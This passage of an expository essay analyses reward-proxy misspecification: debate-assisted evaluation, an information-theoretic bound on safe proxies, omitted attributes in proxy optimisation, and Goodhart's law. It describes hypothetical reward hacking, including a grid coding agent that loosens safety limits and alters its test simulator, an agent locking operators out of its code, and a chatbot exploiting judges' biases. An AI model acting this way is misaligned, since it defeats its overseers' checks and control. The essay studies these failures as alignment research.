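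If each of the two answers is equally likely to be right and judges err equally in both directions, a success rate of 88% after a debate corresponds to a correlation of 0.76 with the truth, and an unaided success rate of 60% corresponds to a correlation of 0.20. The formula for prediction-powered inference implies that the verdicts after a debate could reduce the number of expert labels needed by a factor of 2.4, while the unaided guesses would reduce it by only 4%.

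These figures apply to gaps in knowledge that the researchers created. When a judge hasn't read a story, a debater can supply the missing facts by quoting the text. Quotations may not help someone who can't follow a mathematical proof. The experts' answers may also be wrong, and if evaluators share the experts' misconception, their wrong answers count as successes.

The tests also involve little optimisation against the evaluators. Khan and colleagues made their debaters more persuasive, which made the judges more accurate, but each debater had an opponent with an incentive to expose its errors, and the questions were fixed in advance. A chatbot trained for months on the same judges' approval could find rare answers, like C, that the judges consistently overrate and that the test missed.

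The hardest step is extrapolating from questions that experts can answer to questions they can't. Researchers can widen the gap in ability between evaluators and experts and record how quickly the evaluators' accuracy falls, but the relation between gap and accuracy may change beyond the experts' own ability, just as a surrogate endpoint may fail for a drug with a new mechanism. Some of these questions are answered later, for instance when a forecast comes true or an experiment succeeds. If researchers record the evaluators' verdicts beforehand, they can test them directly, but only for objectives that eventually become observable.

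## How many bits about the true objective must a safe proxy carry?

Developers convey the true objective to an AI system through a limited number of labels, comparisons and written rules. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, calculate the minimum information a proxy must carry before a very capable system can safely maximise it. They conclude that the amount is prohibitive, but this conclusion depends heavily on one quantity, for which they give only a rough guess.

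### The designer's message

In their model, a designer wants an agent to bring about good outcomes. An outcome is a complete course of events. For an agent that maintains a company's software, it would include every future request, all incoming data and every test log. The true objective G gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1. The designer has to write a proxy M, which also scores outcomes, before knowing what the environment is like. The agent then learns how its environment works and follows the policy with the highest average M.

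M depends only on outcomes, not on the actions that led to them. Marklund and colleagues call such objectives "consequentialist". The theorem doesn't cover an objective that rewards a system for imitating human actions.

In the earlier sections, mutual information measured how much a score reveals about the value of one case. Here G and M are whole reward functions, so it measures how much M reveals about the entire table of values in G. Suppose an agent knows that the three answers have true values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but not which answer has which value. If all six orders are equally likely, a proxy that reveals the full order carries log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits about G, while one that reveals only the best answer carries log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits.

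If the designer conveys everything in a k-bit message, then k is at least I(G;M), because the message has an entropy of at most k bits and, by the data-processing inequality, M can't contain more information about G than the message did. Letting the length of the message vary with G saves only about 23 bits out of 2.3 million.

### Two baselines

The model defines catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance. In one, an agent follows a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's values. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. Marklund and colleagues call the best average value of such a policy the "contemporary value".

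Alternatively, the agent could know its environment perfectly and maximise a reward function unrelated to G. A highly capable robot with a random reward function might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. The best average true value such an agent can achieve is the "primordial value", which Marklund and colleagues expect to be far below the contemporary value. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the two. The threshold can be as high as the contemporary value, so a "catastrophic" performance may only be worse than that of an untrained agent.

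They illustrate the danger with a coding agent for an electricity grid, which earns reward for keeping outages low and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them and alters the simulator to keep passing the tests. An incompetent agent couldn't do this, because the operators would reject its code.

The gap between the baselines is itself a substantial assumption. The primordial value is that of the best reward function someone could write without knowing the designer's values. If a reward for "the agent changed nothing" reliably kept the agent idle, the primordial value would be as high as the value of leaving the grid alone, and the gap would disappear. But a capable agent might instead lock the operators out of the code to make sure nobody changed anything.

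### The theorem and its numbers

The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment could bring it about. Average this over all the environments that the agent might face, and let p be the largest average for any single outcome. Let t be the safety threshold, and let b be the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true value obtained in that baseline. If M leads to an average true value of at least t, then

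I(G;M) ≥ (1/p) · [t · log₂(t/b) + (1 − t) · log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b))].

The expression in brackets is the KL divergence between two yes-or-no variables whose probabilities of "yes" are t and b. The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, and that which outcomes are attainable doesn't depend on which are valuable.

With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.01, the bracketed term is 2.33 bits. The table shows the minimum for different values of p, both at this baseline and at a much lower one.

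| Highest expected attainability p | Minimum for b = 0.01 | Minimum for b = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.33 bits | 8.97 bits |
| One in a thousand | 291 bytes | 1.1 kilobytes |
| One in a million | 0.29 megabytes | 1.1 megabytes |
| One in a trillion | 291 gigabytes | 1.1 terabytes |

Dividing the baseline by 10,000 raises the minimum less than fourfold, while dividing p by 1,000 raises it 1,000-fold. Whether the requirement is prohibitive therefore depends mainly on attainability.

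Whether a designer can supply enough information also depends on how they supply it. An ordinary laptop can store 291 gigabytes, but a person who compares two answers supplies at most one bit. At p = one in a million, the designer would need at least 2.3 million comparisons. The 100,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues used for their reward models could be enough only if p were above about one in 43,000.

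Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designer would have to specify "perhaps millions or billions" of outcomes. Neither figure was measured, and the first is hard to reconcile with the theorem. The theorem requires only enough bits to pick out some safe outcome. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, that takes about 6.6 bits, however long a full description would be. For the bracket to reach a terabyte at a threshold of 0.5, the baseline would have to be around 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. A baseline that small is conceivable if almost every possible record of events is meaningless noise, but an AI system could learn to recognise noise from ordinary data, without anyone telling it what people value.

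### A proof for a simple world

Marklund and colleagues also prove the theorem for a simple special case. Each outcome is safe (value 1) with probability b and unsafe (value 0) otherwise. Each outcome is attainable with probability p = 1/L, where L is a whole number, and the agent can bring about any attainable outcome. D(t, b) denotes the expression in brackets.

1. Give every outcome a random label from 1 to L. Then draw one label at random and make exactly the outcomes with that label attainable. Each outcome is attainable with probability 1/L, as required, and the designer knows neither the labels nor the draw.
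2. If the draw is label i, the agent chooses the outcome with the highest M among those labelled i. Let vᵢ be the probability that this outcome is safe. The agent's average true value is the average of v₁ to v_L.
3. A choice made without information about G is safe with probability b. Mutual information is the KL divergence between the actual combination of values and choice and a combination in which the choice ignores the values. If we record only whether the chosen outcome is safe, the divergence can't increase, and it becomes D(vᵢ, b). So M must carry at least D(vᵢ, b) bits about the outcomes labelled i.
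4. No outcome has two labels, and the values are independent, so the amounts add up. M carries at least D(v₁, b) + … + D(v_L, b) bits.
5. D is a convex function of its first argument, so the average of these L terms is at least D evaluated at the average of the vᵢ. If that average is at least t, the total is at least L · D(t, b), which is D(t, b)/p.

The general proof follows the same idea. It adds half the standard deviation to the baseline because values can be negative there.

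### The contingency plan

The factor 1/p arises because the designer doesn't know which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. Suppose a filter will block one of the three answers at random. A proxy that identifies only the best answer carries 1.6 bits, but it doesn't help if the filter blocks that answer. To ensure that the agent gives the best remaining answer, the proxy must also specify which of the other two is better, which raises the total to 2.6 bits.

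Marklund and colleagues describe the general case as a contingency plan. The designer lists safe outcomes, and the agent goes down the list until it finds one it can attain. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the agent goes through a million entries on average.

In the simple world, such a list comes fairly close to the theoretical minimum. With b = 0.01 and p = one in a million, a list of about 683,000 safe outcomes is enough for an average value of 0.5. Indicating where the next safe outcome is takes about 8 bits, so the whole list takes about 5.5 million bits, and the minimum is 2.3 million.

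A safe proxy must carry the minimum number of bits, but carrying them doesn't guarantee safety, since the proxy M = −G carries as many bits about the true objective G as M = G does. A proxy's bits could also be about outcomes that the agent will never be able to reach. A developer therefore can't show that a reward model is safe by counting the bits in its training data.

### How much do similar outcomes help?

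The assumption of independent values is the least realistic part of the theorem. It implies that knowing one outcome is good gives no information about any other, however similar. Suppose each outcome includes the results of 20 coin tosses that nobody cares about. No agent can choose the results, so any exact outcome has an attainability of at most roughly one in a million, and the minimum is 2.4 million bits. That would be correct only if every sequence of heads and tails had its own independent effect on the outcome's value.

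A second theorem removes this problem by sorting outcomes into known groups. All outcomes in a group have the same value, and the values of different groups are independent. The formula stays the same, except that p becomes the highest expected attainability of any group. If we group together outcomes that differ only in the coin tosses, the agent may be able to reach a group with certainty, in which case the minimum drops to 2.33 bits.

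Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping won't help much in practice, because they expect similar outcomes in a deterministic environment to be about equally attainable. If all the outcomes in a group are attainable, or none are, the group is no easier to reach than a single outcome, and the minimum doesn't change. The coin tosses are a counterexample, because once we know how the coins will land, one outcome in the group is attainable and a million similar ones are not.

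The useful number is how many unpredictable facts affect both which outcomes the agent can attain and how good those outcomes are. Twenty independent yes-or-no facts like this, such as which power lines are down, could restore the factor of a million. A list of such facts for a real task would be better evidence than a guess about complete outcomes.

Even the second theorem assumes that nothing learned about one group applies to another, though people generalise this way whenever they state a rule. "Keep the hospitals supplied", for example, applies whichever power lines are broken. If G were a weighted sum of 1,000 known features and 20 bits were enough to specify each weight, G would contain only 20,000 bits, or 2.5 kilobytes. A proxy can't carry more information about G than G contains, so a safe proxy could not need more than that. Marklund and colleagues leave such forms of generalisation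 to future work, so their claim that the results apply to any objective from current industrial training is too strong.

### A fixed objective and a perfect maximiser

The designer in the model communicates with the agent only once. If the agent could first learn which outcomes are attainable and then ask about them, no contingency plan would be needed. In the simple world, the agent could describe attainable outcomes one at a time and ask whether each is safe. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, the agent would need about 100 questions on average, and the answers would carry about 8 bits in total instead of millions.

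Marklund and colleagues recommend research on updating objectives in this way. But the method requires the designer to judge an outcome correctly from its description. That may be difficult for the outcomes that matter most, since a capable agent could propose things that no human evaluator understands.

The model also assumes that the agent finds the exact maximum of M. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously*, approximation, estimation and optimisation errors guarantee that trained models deviate from their specified objective. A system that optimises M badly may stop before it reaches the harmful extremes. But training could also produce a system that competently pursues a different objective, and the information requirement would then apply to that objective. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that systems with frozen parameters don't explicitly optimise an objective once they are in use,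 and that their theory doesn't establish when such systems are safe.

### A small amount of information under limited optimisation

A proxy that carries almost no information can still be useful if the agent doesn't optimise it too strongly. Marklund and colleagues call this "Goldilocks' law" and prove it as their third theorem. The agent starts from an even mixture of the best uninformed policies and maximises average M with a KL penalty for moving away from that mixture. For any number of bits above zero, there is a proxy carrying at most that many bits, and a penalty strength, for which the average true value exceeds the contemporary value. The only condition is that some policies in the mixture may turn out to be better than others.

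The proof uses the proxy M = ηG + noise, where η is a small positive number and the noise is independent of G. As optimisation begins, the average true value rises at a rate of η times the variance of true value among the policies in the mixture. This rate is positive, so optimising under a sufficiently strong penalty increases the average true value.

The gain may be tiny. Suppose one of two policies is worth 1 and the other 0, and the agent doesn't know which is which. If η = 0.01 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the proxy carries about 0.00004 bits. At a penalty of λ = 10, the average true value rises from 0.5 to 0.50025.

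The same calculation explains why mild training improved the chatbot in the three-answer example. With a KL penalty, the average of G initially rises with 1/λ at a rate equal to the covariance of M and G under the reference policy, which is about 0.01 in that example. A positive correlation under the reference policy is therefore enough for some improvement. The theorem shows only that a suitable proxy and penalty exist, and a designer would still need to know when to stop.

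### What happens to features that the proxy leaves out

Counting bits doesn't show which information is missing. An earlier paper, *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), models a world with several attributes that people care about. True utility rises with each attribute, but the proxy depends on only some of them. Each attribute has a lowest possible value, and because resources are limited, beyond a certain point one attribute can increase only if another decreases.

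"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its minimum there. Otherwise the agent could reduce an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to increase one the proxy includes.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Utility is the sum of advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, and the squares of these four values can add up to at most 100. Utility is highest, at 20, when each value is 5. Suppose the system starts at 3, 3, 6 and 6, with a utility of 18, and the proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Utility may rise to 20 on the way, but if no value can fall below zero, the system ends at 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, with a utility of 14.1.

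Very little extra information would prevent most of this loss. If the proxy included diversity and well-being at half their proper weight, the system would end at 6.3, 6.3, 3.2 and 3.2, a total of 19.0. Four weights determine the value of every state in this world, which makes it the opposite of a world where the values are independent. The result depends on the curved resource limit. If the four attributes had to add up to a fixed total instead, the system would still give diversity and well-being nothing.

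Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also ask when optimising a proxy can reduce true utility without limit. They assume that, for every level of utility, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and reach that level is compact, even when the attributes' lower limits are ignored. Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any direction either exhausts the resources or takes utility below that level. They prove that under this condition, optimising any proxy that omits an attribute eventually pushes utility below any chosen level, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

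In the philosophical paper *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth disputes this condition on two grounds. The first is the proviso. Suppose true utility is the sum of two features, happiness x and beauty y, with neither below zero and 2ˣ + 2ʸ at most 20. Maximising x alone leads to x = 4.25 and y = 0. Utility falls from 6 to 4.25 if both features started at 3, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if both started at 2. The compactness condition holds in both cases, so it doesn't determine whether optimising the proxy does harm.

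Neth's other objection is that the condition excludes any utility function with a lower limit, although proxies can obviously fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth proposes two replacements:

- Minimal Balance: in every feasible state with the highest true utility, some omitted feature is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then never leads to the best state.
- Actual Balance: some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and every feasible state in which it is at its minimum is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy then eventually makes things worse than they are.

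In the example with happiness and beauty, Minimal Balance holds for both starting points, but Actual Balance holds only for the world that starts at 3 and 3. The new conditions match the outcomes better, though Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. Given that optimisation drives the omitted features to their minimum, Actual Balance adds only that this would be worse than the present. It is useful in practice because people can judge, without measuring utility exactly, whether any gain in the proxy could make up for losing a particular feature altogether. Neth also points out that all these results concern the long run and don't show how soon the harm begins.

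### Is an approximately correct objective enough?

In *Why Agent Foundations?*, Wentworth argues that proxies which seem approximately right break down under strong optimisation. In a well-known story, a Soviet factory made tiny, useless nails when planners rewarded the number of nails, and huge, useless ones when they rewarded total weight. Wentworth therefore looks for "True Names", mathematical definitions that still capture a concept however hard someone optimises for them.

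Wentworth's example is a device that might leak secrets by radio. Engineers could make the radio signal uncorrelated with the secrets, but an adversary might still recover them from more complex statistical patterns. If the mutual information between the signal and the secrets is zero, no analysis of the signal can recover anything about them. A commenter objected that no finite set of measurements can confirm that mutual information is exactly zero. Another replied that engineers always work within tolerances and can add shielding until the leak is small enough.

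In the discussion below *Why Agent Foundations?*, Wentworth qualifies this by saying that "Goodhart problems are about generalization, not approximation." If the proxy M is within ε of the true objective G for every option, maximising M loses at most 2ε of G, because M can overrate the chosen option by at most ε and underrate the best option by at most ε.

The three-answer example comes close to this worst case. Adding 0.02 to every score changes no decision and leaves the scores too low by 0.26 for A and 0.10 for B, and too high by 0.26 for C. The loss can be at most 0.52, and maximising M loses 0.50. If every error were below 0.15, the loss would be below 0.3, and the chatbot would choose A.

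An approximate objective is therefore enough if the approximation holds for every option, not just on average under the reference policy. Unlike the results about selection, this argument doesn't require independent errors or thin tails.

The disagreement with Marklund and colleagues is therefore about G itself. If the value of each outcome is independent of all the others, a proxy can be close to G everywhere only if it contains separate information about every outcome, which rules out a short definition. Wentworth's search can succeed only if what people value has enough structure for a short definition to cover situations that nobody has described. A theorem that assumes independent values can't show whether what people value has that structure.
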